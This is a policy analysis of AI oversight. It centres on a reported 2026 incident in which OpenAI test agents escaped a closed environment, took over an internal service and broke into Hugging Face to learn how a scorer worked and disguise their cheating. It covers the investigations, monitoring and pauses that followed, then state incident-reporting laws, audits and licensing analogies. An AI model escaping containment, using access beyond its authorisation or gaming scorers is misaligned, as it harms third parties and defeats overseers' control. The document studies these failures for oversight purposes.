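Sam Altman's dismissal as chief executive of OpenAI in November 2023 showed that a board needs the support of staff and investors as well as the legal right to act. After the company's nonprofit board dismissed him, nearly all the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return. He was back within a week, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The board had not given a clear safety reason for the dismissal, so the case does not prove that a safety committee would fail.

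### Who knew about the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, carrying out long tasks by operating software themselves. It had turned off many of the usual safeguards so that the models would show their full abilities, and relied on a closed environment to contain them. Some of the agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

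The following timeline comes mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The 17 July entry comes from *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used an unauthorised message board, and agents reached the internet against the rules | One team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity | On-call staff, who traced it to the message board and decided that the test could continue |
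| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken over a shared internal service | OpenAI's security staff, whose leaders did not learn how important the message board was; testing resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI; Hugging Face detected an intruder within days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion, which it had also reported to the police | The public, but not whose AI was responsible |
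| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data | OpenAI still did not know that its agents were involved |
| 19 July | An alert showed suspicious activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's security staff, who saw no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two companies compared evidence, and it matched | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI admitted its role | Everyone |

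Hugging Face therefore noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explained that an AI system had driven the whole intrusion, but that the company did not know which model had been used. OpenAI identified the model a week after the attack ended. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. They also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring.

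OpenAI had three earlier opportunities to stop them, in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. Each time, some staff saw part of the problem, but the people who could have acted did not learn its full extent. Similarly, in 2004 the Beijing virology institute did not raise the alarm about its first SARS cases. A board committee is little help in such cases because it can only act on what managers tell it.

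OpenAI also had a monitoring system that reads models' written reasoning, but was not using it on these tests. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the current version of this system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Tests after the incident also suggested that the instructions and software around OpenAI's public products can make such attacks over 100 times less likely. OpenAI therefore had many of the safeguards but did not apply them to the most dangerous work. Fouchier's estimate for his influenza laboratory left out this kind of joint failure, in which several precautions are absent at once.

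The safeguards on commercial models also hindered the victim, Hugging Face. When it tried to use leading models to analyse the attack, their filters could not distinguish a defender from a hacker and blocked its requests. It had to switch to a model whose weights anyone can download.

### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI risk, to examine what the agents had done. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

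OpenAI (2026) first described the attack as an attempt by models to steal the answers to a test. The investigators later found that the agents had already discovered how to produce the answers. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. This didn't help them, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its answer. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

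The new explanation is more worrying because an AI that tries to fool an automatic check might also try to fool safety checks. However, the investigators and OpenAI both found little sign that the agents had tried to deceive people. Some agents refused to take part and wrote in their reasoning that the attack was wrong.

Greenblatt (2026), in a post with the same title, explains that under their agreement with OpenAI, the investigators could not assess the company's safeguards, how far the break-in went, or how well the company had investigated itself. They took no payment, and they praised OpenAI for sharing about 1,300 records of the agents' work. But almost all their data came from 7 to 13 July, so the public has only OpenAI's account of the missed warnings in May and June.

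METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models involved and their training data. It has collected 44 cases in which large companies' AI agents misbehaved, for example by defying users' wishes, escaping from tests or inventing results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

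### Who had to be told?

Hugging Face reported the attack to the police and the public before it knew who was responsible, and promised to contact any customers or partners whose data had been affected. OpenAI notified Hugging Face on 20 July and the public a day later. It also notified the maker of the software its agents had exploited, and briefed its board committee. Several state attorneys general asked OpenAI to keep its documents, and Alabama's issued a subpoena.

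It is less clear whether OpenAI had to report the attack to a government. California's SB 53 requires reports of certain AI safety incidents, but its definitions mostly involve death, injury or harm on a much larger scale. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but not in tests designed to provoke that behaviour.

OpenAI also found more organisations that it had reason to inform. On 28 July it said it had found only a small number of other cases in which its models had used somebody else's account. By late October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Those organisations might not have found out if OpenAI had stopped looking in July.

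On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the number of known cases later rose to four. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also said that one of its models had hacked real systems during testing.

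Anthropic deserves credit for reporting cases that might otherwise have stayed private, but the timing suggests that it found them because OpenAI's incident prompted it to look. If so, its own controls had missed the earliest break-in for about three months. The affected organisations could not have relied on Anthropic to warn them at the time.

### What the companies stopped

For two weeks in August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for the latest models it intended to release. Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not continue their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

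Monitoring under the new rules also added about 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covered, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Staff who receive a serious alert now have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. On 27 June, by contrast, the test continued because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it.

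Anthropic took similar steps. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI had another incident on 20 September, when a model in training gained limited internet access. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the new monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The same process had taken days in July. But the improved containment had failed less than a month after the big training run restarted.

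OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to escape from the closed environment. The agents found previously unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it had found no easy way for the agents to escape without being detected by its monitors. OpenAI has since added a central control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

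OpenAI also gave up its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In the company's own tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). On 18 November OpenAI still cited it as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time.

This is the strongest example of restraint, since OpenAI had a nearly finished product and a release date. It also raises doubts about how far to rely on tests of an earlier version. OpenAI had called the first Astra its most aligned model, partly because it never attempted a forbidden shortcut in simulations based on the Hugging Face attack, while Sol did in 56% of them. Within a month, a newer version of Astra had trouble keeping to its limits.

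### The promise to let evaluators in

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access. Each company could do this without a rival's consent, but by the end of November neither had shown publicly that it had kept the promise in full.

A pilot review at OpenAI suggests why this access is useful. METR and Redwood announced on 22 October that they had found several new weaknesses in the company's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its public products, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. An evaluator working permanently at the company could check them.

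Such evaluators would still depend on the company's goodwill. OpenAI decided what the August investigators could examine, and a company could also limit what evaluators who work in its offices every day can examine. Their access would be much more valuable if the company could not withdraw it after an unwelcome finding.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers of oversight. Each company should have controls that monitor its models for dangerous abilities and prevent them from hacking other systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator should check them again, and an independent board committee should receive the results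 and make sure the company fixes any problems.

Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign the accord. It is not legally enforceable, although its text says its measures could become law later. It creates no government auditor or common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could pass audits of very different quality.

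On 3 December the administration and the companies agreed on some dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for the controls and will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

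The accord sets no penalty for missing these dates, but they are easy to check, and missing one would be embarrassing for a company after such a public signing. It will be harder to tell whether an auditor has had enough access or whether a company's minimum standards are any good.

OpenAI already had safety staff and a board committee in July, but they did not prevent the Hugging Face attack. An outside auditor might have done more by asking which safeguards were active during internal tests. The auditor would have needed access to those tests as well as to the products that customers use.

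### Did voluntary controls fail or work?

The evidence that the controls failed is strongest for detection. Hugging Face found the attack before OpenAI did, although OpenAI had far more information and several weeks' warning. OpenAI's public admission is weaker evidence of voluntary honesty than it seems, because Hugging Face had already gone to the police and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Staying silent would have been a considerable risk for OpenAI.

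The companies' later behaviour is better evidence that voluntary controls can work. OpenAI detected the September incident itself, stopped its most valuable training, and then held back a model that it could have sold. It also told many organisations about activity that they might not have noticed. OpenAI responded much faster in September than in July, which suggests that it had learned something from July.

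But OpenAI's two general pauses lasted only about 25 days in total, while the common rule in Gan's model would slow the race by years. The company also chose when to resume. August's pause and most of the new monitoring came after an attack on somebody else had publicly embarrassed OpenAI, so they reveal less about how it would respond to a danger that only its own staff knew about.

People could learn from the July accident because the harm was limited and they could stop the agents. One of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot on the blog Planned Obsolescence and thought it might be the last. A company that learned only after losing control of a much more capable model might be unable to apply the lesson.

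Voluntary controls are also hard to judge from the cases that companies announce. If staff at another company dismissed an alert last spring and nothing bad followed, there would be no pause to count and probably no public report.

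## Can disclosure, incident reports and outside audits give warning in time?

Three American states have passed laws that require AI companies to report their most serious failures to the state. Each company still decides how to manage the dangers of its models, but it must publish its rules and follow them.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains why the state starts by making companies produce evidence, which it can use to write better rules later. AI changes so fast that legislating early may fix the wrong rules in place, but waiting may leave people unprotected. The state trusts companies to design their own safeguards, since they have most of the expertise, and keeps some power to check their claims.

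None of the three state laws creates inspectors for AI companies, whereas a 1987 nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union put American inspectors outside the gates of a Soviet missile factory. Officials have to rely on documents, employees who speak up and, in Illinois, auditors whom the company hires. Independent experts are also scarce. One person who helped write the Carnegie report has since joined Anthropic, another now works for the California agency that receives the companies' reports, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI.

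### What the three laws require

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, was the first of three state laws on frontier AI safety. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes it as the template for the laws in New York and Illinois. New York had planned to define large developers by computation, but an amendment changed the test to revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. Illinois enacted its law in July 2026. Its governor, JB Pritzker, said that Congress and the president should be passing a similar law but had been unwilling to, according to the Daily Herald.

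The table compares the texts of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
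| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations in training | Same | Same |
| "Large" developers, with extra duties | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new model they release | Same, but the framework must go into detail | Same as California, plus a summary and a redacted copy of a yearly audit |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | 72 hours, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, to the state's emergency agency and the attorney general |
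| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | Same |
| Internal use | Confidential summary of risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses | Same, but the state must agree to a different schedule | Similar to New York |
| Whistleblowers | Ban on retaliation, an anonymous internal channel, and special help in court | No section on them | Ban on retaliation and an anonymous channel, without the special help in court |
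| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

In all three states, the attorney general can seek a fine from a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, so a voluntary promise becomes binding once the company publishes it there. However, the company can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which is the kind of change that SB 53 allows. A vague promise is also harder to break than a precise one, so the threat of a fine may encourage companies to make vaguer promises.

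Any developer that trains a large enough model must report incidents, but only those with revenue above $500 million face a fine for failing to. A well-funded start-up with no revenue could therefore ignore this duty without being fined.

Most of what the states learn will stay confidential, because all three laws exempt incident reports and summaries of internal risks from public records rules. The public will get a yearly overview with the companies' names removed. California's first overview is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's will follow in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

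### Applying the laws to the Hugging Face attack

SB 53 was the only one of these laws in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But all three define a "critical safety incident" in nearly identical words, so the same test applies under each.

| What counts as a critical safety incident | Did the attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury | No, because nobody reported any injury |
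| A catastrophic risk comes true: more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property damage exceeds $1 billion, through one of several causes | No. An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the causes, but nobody has reported damage on that scale |
| A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | No. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but again without injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Arguable |

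The attack arguably fits the last category. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke its models into deceiving it, so the exception for tests might not apply. The agents also tried to make their cheating look legitimate to the automatic scorer. But the scorer is not obviously one of OpenAI's safety controls, and the investigators found little sign that the agents had tried to deceive people. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California officials concluded the attack did not meet the threshold for a report. New York and Illinois would probably have concluded the same, so none of the three laws would clearly have required OpenAI to tell anyone.

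If the last category had applied, OpenAI, which learned on 20 July that its agents were responsible, would have had until 23 July to tell the authorities in New York and Illinois and until 4 August to tell California's. But it disclosed this publicly on 21 July, so a report on either deadline would have come too late to warn anyone.

An earlier report might have helped. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken over one of the company's internal services. If that discovery had triggered the reporting deadlines, OpenAI would have had to tell New York and Illinois by 8 July, three days before the break-in began. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. A shorter deadline could be useful, but only if the law also covers near misses. The quarterly summaries of internal risk would have been little help, because they cover only risks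 that the company itself has assessed as potentially catastrophic, and they can arrive months later.

The threshold for reporting is lower in biology, where a laboratory with NIH support must report even a possible exposure at biosafety level 3 (BSL-3). Three of the four categories of incident in the AI laws require a report only after harm has occurred.

Since 1976, pilots have been able to report near misses in confidence to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. NASA receives around 100,000 reports a year, most of them about events in which nobody was hurt. AI companies would have more reason to report near misses if they got similar protection, though a regulator would still have to punish companies that hid them.

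California could have adopted a broader definition through an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required a report within 72 hours of certain incidents that increased the risk of severe harm, including a model acting on its own without a user's request. According to Pho, Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom was wrong to veto the first one.

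OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The proposal would require developers to watch for serious incidents while a model is still being trained or tested. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's definition of a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face break-in fits that definition well. The takeover of OpenAI's own service on 5 July fits less well, because no other organisation's security was involved. A duty to watch for incidents is different from a duty to report them, so lawmakers would need to add a reporting duty explicitly.

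New York may be able to fix the problem more easily than California. Its new office can write regulations and consider extra reporting requirements. These might cover near misses, although a company could argue in court that requiring such reports goes beyond the act. California's Department of Technology must suggest updates every year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but it isn't required to do the same for the definition of an incident.

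### The federal instruction to report

The federal government has taken a broader but much less formal approach. In October 2026 the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's AI task force, warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence, is to build a system to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and other problems.

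The Hugging Face attack would clearly have fallen within the instruction, but the instruction has no legal force of its own. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October. It gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Until it adopts a formal rule, a company cannot look up exactly what it must report, or by when.

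Companies may still obey, because the administration had already used export controls to block two of Anthropic's models and few would want to risk further action. Such a threat can get results quickly, but officials can apply it selectively. A federal rule would be more reliable. The state laws provide for one, because a developer can comply with their incident rules by following a federal standard that the state has accepted as at least roughly equivalent. Illinois would also want that standard to include audits.

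### Employees who speak up

An employee may recognise a danger long before the company decides it has had an incident. Ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal conduct, but much of what could go wrong at an AI company is legal. SB 53 also protects employees who report lawful conduct if they have reasonable cause to believe it poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.

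These employees can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it a monthly update. The company's officers and directors must see the complaints, except any about themselves, at least once a quarter. That might bring a long-running problem to the board's attention, but at OpenAI only two weeks separated the alert of 27 June from the break-in.

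California also makes it easier for an employee to win in court. Suppose a company fires a safety researcher a month after she contacts the attorney general. If she shows that her report probably contributed to the decision, the company has to prove, to a higher standard, that it would have fired her anyway. While the case is pending, a judge can order the company to stop retaliating. If she wins, it may have to pay her legal fees.

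Illinois copied most of these protections but left out the special court rules, so an employee there could sue only under the state's general whistleblower law. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

The biggest weakness of the new protections in California and Illinois is that they cover only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An ordinary engineer who notices strange behaviour might not qualify, and outside evaluators are not covered because they are not employees. None of these laws pays whistleblowers a reward, unlike the False Claims Act in federally funded biology.

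### Can an auditor be honest about a paying client?

Illinois requires a yearly audit. California and New York have no comparable requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), another law firm's summary. The White House accord also includes outside auditors, but no law requires its signatories to hire them.

Under the Illinois law, a large developer picks and pays its own auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor has a right to see whatever it reasonably needs. These rules are sensible, but a developer might still decide not to rehire an auditor that writes a harsh report.

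Economists tested this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories already had to hire auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants. About half the plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other half, the researchers made several changes:

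1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, so the plants no longer controlled the money.
3. They sent other technicians to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a process called back-checking.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the standard.

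Plants with the new kind of audit also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts. The regulator could close a plant or have its water and electricity cut off, so plants had good reason to worry about an honest report. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed.

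More inspection does not always help. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes a related experiment in which the same economists arranged many more government inspections of plants in Gujarat, but average pollution hardly fell. The regulator was already inspecting many of the worst plants, and most of the extra visits went to plants whose violations were too small for it to punish.

### When Boeing checked its own aircraft

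A government can save itself more work by letting a company's employees check its work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long authorised staff at aircraft makers, who know the aircraft much better than any official could, to approve parts of a design on its behalf. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that taking the work back would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Flying is also very safe, which counts in favour of the arrangement.

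Outside oversight failed badly with Boeing's 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. In its final report in 2020, a US House of Representatives committee found that the FAA had delegated too much of the certification work to Boeing and had not properly understood the software.

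Some people at Boeing had a warning in 2012, when a company test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to the software activating in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. According to the committee, at least four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this, but none of them told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who did this work for the FAA said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

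These employees had expertise and access that outside auditors often lack. But Boeing decided their pay and promotions, and the FAA relied on them to pass on bad news. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each person who does this work and banned companies from interfering with them.

### What this means for AI audits and laboratory inspections

Safety staff at AI companies are in much the same position as those at Boeing. They see the risks best, but they work for the company, and the government learns mostly what the company passes on. A regulator that relies on them should at least know their names, talk to them without their managers present, and be able to protect their jobs.

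A state could also copy most of the Gujarat design for outside audits. New York and Illinois already plan to charge large developers for the cost of running their laws. Either state could collect audit fees the same way, choose the auditor and pay it directly. The state could then have a second team repeat a few of the tests, or check that the company had fixed the weaknesses the auditor found.

Assigning auditors at random will be difficult at first, because few organisations can audit a frontier AI company, and some of their staff used to work at one. Back-checks are also harder than in Gujarat, where a technician could measure a chimney's emissions and compare the reading with a legal limit. No instrument measures whether an AI model will stay under control, so two honest auditors could reasonably disagree.

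The Illinois audit partly avoids this difficulty because its scope is narrower. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls and say whether it has substantially complied with the law's main requirements, including its own safety framework. The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is strict enough, so an honest auditor could give a clean report to a company with weak rules. The company can also restrict note-taking and copying during the audit, and the law entitles the state only to a redacted version of the report, which will make it hard for officials to judge how good the auditor was.

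Biology labs are easier to check because much of their safety equipment resembles a factory's. An inspector can measure whether air flows into the room, test the filters and check whether the waste steriliser gets hot enough. Labs commonly hire contractors to test their safety cabinets each year. A regulator could assign those contractors at random and repeat a few of their tests at little expense.

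Judgments about whether an experiment is too dangerous are harder to check. The scientist and colleagues at the same institution make these judgments first, which is closer to Boeing's system than to an independent audit. The central audits of "no" answers under the US policy of July 2026 are a kind of back-check, but they do not cover a private lab with no federal money.

### Does information stop anything?

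Critics of disclosure laws say that a company can report a danger and then carry on. None of the three states lets an official halt a training run because it looks dangerous. New York and Illinois bar large developers from operating there without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement is a form listing names, addresses and owners, and the main penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

The critics also doubt that the state will find out when a company breaks the rules. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation shortly before the law took effect, predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The Hugging Face attack is consistent with that prediction, because it came to light without any report under SB 53.

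Supporters reply that regulators cannot write good rules about something they do not understand. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later regulation without halting the progress of a useful technology. Ziosi and her co-authors call the law a first step, and they agree that California still has to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates its own development.

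Disclosure is a good place to begin, because a regulator that had never seen a safety framework would probably have written a poor rule about what to put in one. Even a report that nobody acts on may make a company more careful, since the company has to write down what it knew and when, and a court or a journalist may read it later. But this argument for disclosure works only if the state collects the evidence that matters. The best-known AI incident of 2026 fell outside California's definition, so lawmakers who rely on the yearly reports could conclude from a short list that little had gone wrong.

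Even a perfect report alone would not have stopped the agents. Suppose OpenAI had told California about the takeover of its internal service on 8 July. The Office of Emergency Services could have passed the report to the attorney general, the governor or the federal government, and perhaps advised OpenAI to stop. But SB 53 gave the office no power to order OpenAI to suspend the test, which had resumed the day before.

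## Should a lab need permission to proceed, and who can order it to stop?

A lab that needs a licence must satisfy a regulator that its work is safe before it starts. The law has to define which activities need permission and what standard they must meet, and the regulator must be able to judge the work, inspect it once it is under way, and refuse or halt it. California's SB 53 defines which AI developers it covers but provides none of the other elements. Some other dangerous private work is already subject to all of them.

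### Licences for dangerous pathogens

In 1995, Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio laboratory technician, bought plague bacteria by mail. Owning them was legal, so prosecutors could convict him only of fraud. Congress responded with rules on shipping dangerous pathogens, and after the anthrax letters of 2001 it extended the rules to cover possession. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture now enforce them through the Federal Select Agent Program.

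An organisation that wants to hold any of several dozen listed pathogens and toxins must register, regardless of who funds its research. It must tell the government which agents it will use, where and why, and write plans for safety, security and emergencies. Inspectors visit before registration and usually at least every three years afterwards, and they may arrive unannounced. Some experiments, such as making a listed pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors use against it, need separate approval. Anyone who knowingly holds a listed agent without registering can go to prison for up to five years.

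The US select agent program has stopped work at powerful institutions. In 2007 the CDC suspended all select agent research at Texas A&M University, which had failed to report that a worker had caught brucellosis and that others had been exposed to Q fever. The university later paid $1 million. In 2019 the CDC halted work at the US Army's main biodefense laboratory, partly because the laboratory was not reliably decontaminating its wastewater.

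The Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, uncovered the Texas infection by obtaining the university's documents under public records law. A private company has no duty to answer such requests, so its regulator depends more on inspections and on staff who report problems.

The program's main weakness is its fixed list. The SARS virus caused an epidemic in 2003 and escaped from several laboratories over the next year, but the government did not add it to the list until 2012. The list does let a lab look up whether it needs to register, without judging the danger itself. Officials can also list a type of experiment instead of a species. In 2021 they added viruses made by putting harmful genes from the original SARS virus into the one that causes COVID-19.

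### Canada licenses the lab, whoever pays

Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, fully in force since December 2015, is much broader. Almost anyone who works with a pathogen in risk groups 2 to 4 needs a licence, including companies that have never had a public grant. The act also covers an unlisted pathogen if it meets the legal definition of one of those groups. Licence holders must appoint a biological safety officer and report accidents, and the government can suspend or revoke a licence.

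Under this law, the lab in Reedley would have committed an offence just by storing its vials without a licence, if they held the dengue and hepatitis viruses that the CDC thought were present. Jia Bei Zhu might not have applied for a licence, but officials who found the vials would have had clear authority to act.

But a licence to handle pathogens does not mean that anyone has considered whether a particular experiment is wise. A regulator can thoroughly check a lab's doors, staff and waste system and still miss the most important thing about its research. In 2016, a WHO committee discussed the synthesis of horsepox by a team at the University of Alberta in Canada, and suggested that the authorities who dealt with the team may not have fully appreciated the work's significance.

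### Nuclear reactors and a numerical goal

An American company needs federal permission to build a nuclear reactor and to run it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has also roughly defined how safe a reactor should be. In 1986 it set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident. Accidents of all kinds then killed about 5 in every 10,000 Americans a year, so the goal allows a risk of about 5 in 10 million a year. The commission set a similar goal for cancer deaths.

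Engineers usually work with a simpler target, that serious damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. With about 95 reactors in the country, that is roughly one such accident a century. To check a design, engineers estimate how often each pump, valve and operator will fail, and work out which combinations would lead to an accident. They also look for single events, such as an earthquake, that could disable several safeguards at once. The commission uses the goals to guide its rules, not as legal limits for each plant.

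A goal for individual risk would work badly for pandemics. Lipsitch and Inglesby's low estimate for a laboratory working on a deadly influenza virus is 2,000 expected deaths a year. That is an annual risk of 1 in 4 million for each of the world's eight billion people, about half of what the nuclear goal allows, so the laboratory would pass the test for a nuclear plant. A biology regulator would need to limit total expected harm, and would have to choose between risk estimates that differ by a factor of millions.

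AI regulators have even less evidence for estimating risk. Nuclear engineers have decades of data on how often valves stick, but nobody knows how often a new AI model will evade its controls, or all the ways it could, so a precise risk estimate would mostly reflect the assumptions behind it.

Regulators can still copy the parts of nuclear oversight that do not require an estimate of the chance of an accident. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. It did not have to calculate how much this raised the chance of a meltdown. The plant stayed closed for about two years.

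Nuclear licensing is also the usual example of how long permission can take. The companies behind two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied in 2008 and received their licences in 2012, though construction problems caused most of the later delay. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors, but even 18 months would be a very long time in AI.

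### Can an inspector enter without a warrant?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. Marshall v. Barlow's (1978) concerned a federal workplace safety inspector who tried to search an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho without a warrant. The owner refused, and the Supreme Court sided with him. But the court made such warrants fairly easy to get. An inspector does not need evidence of a violation if a neutral plan, such as a schedule of routine visits, shows why the business is due for inspection.

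Owners in some industries can expect less privacy than other business owners because their industries have long been closely regulated. In New York v. Burger (1987), the US Supreme Court upheld a warrantless police search of a Brooklyn junkyard. It held that such searches require a substantial public interest, a real need to inspect without a warrant, and a law that tells owners what to expect and limits when, where and what officials may search. In a 2015 case about hotel records, the court noted that it had put only four industries in this group: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards.

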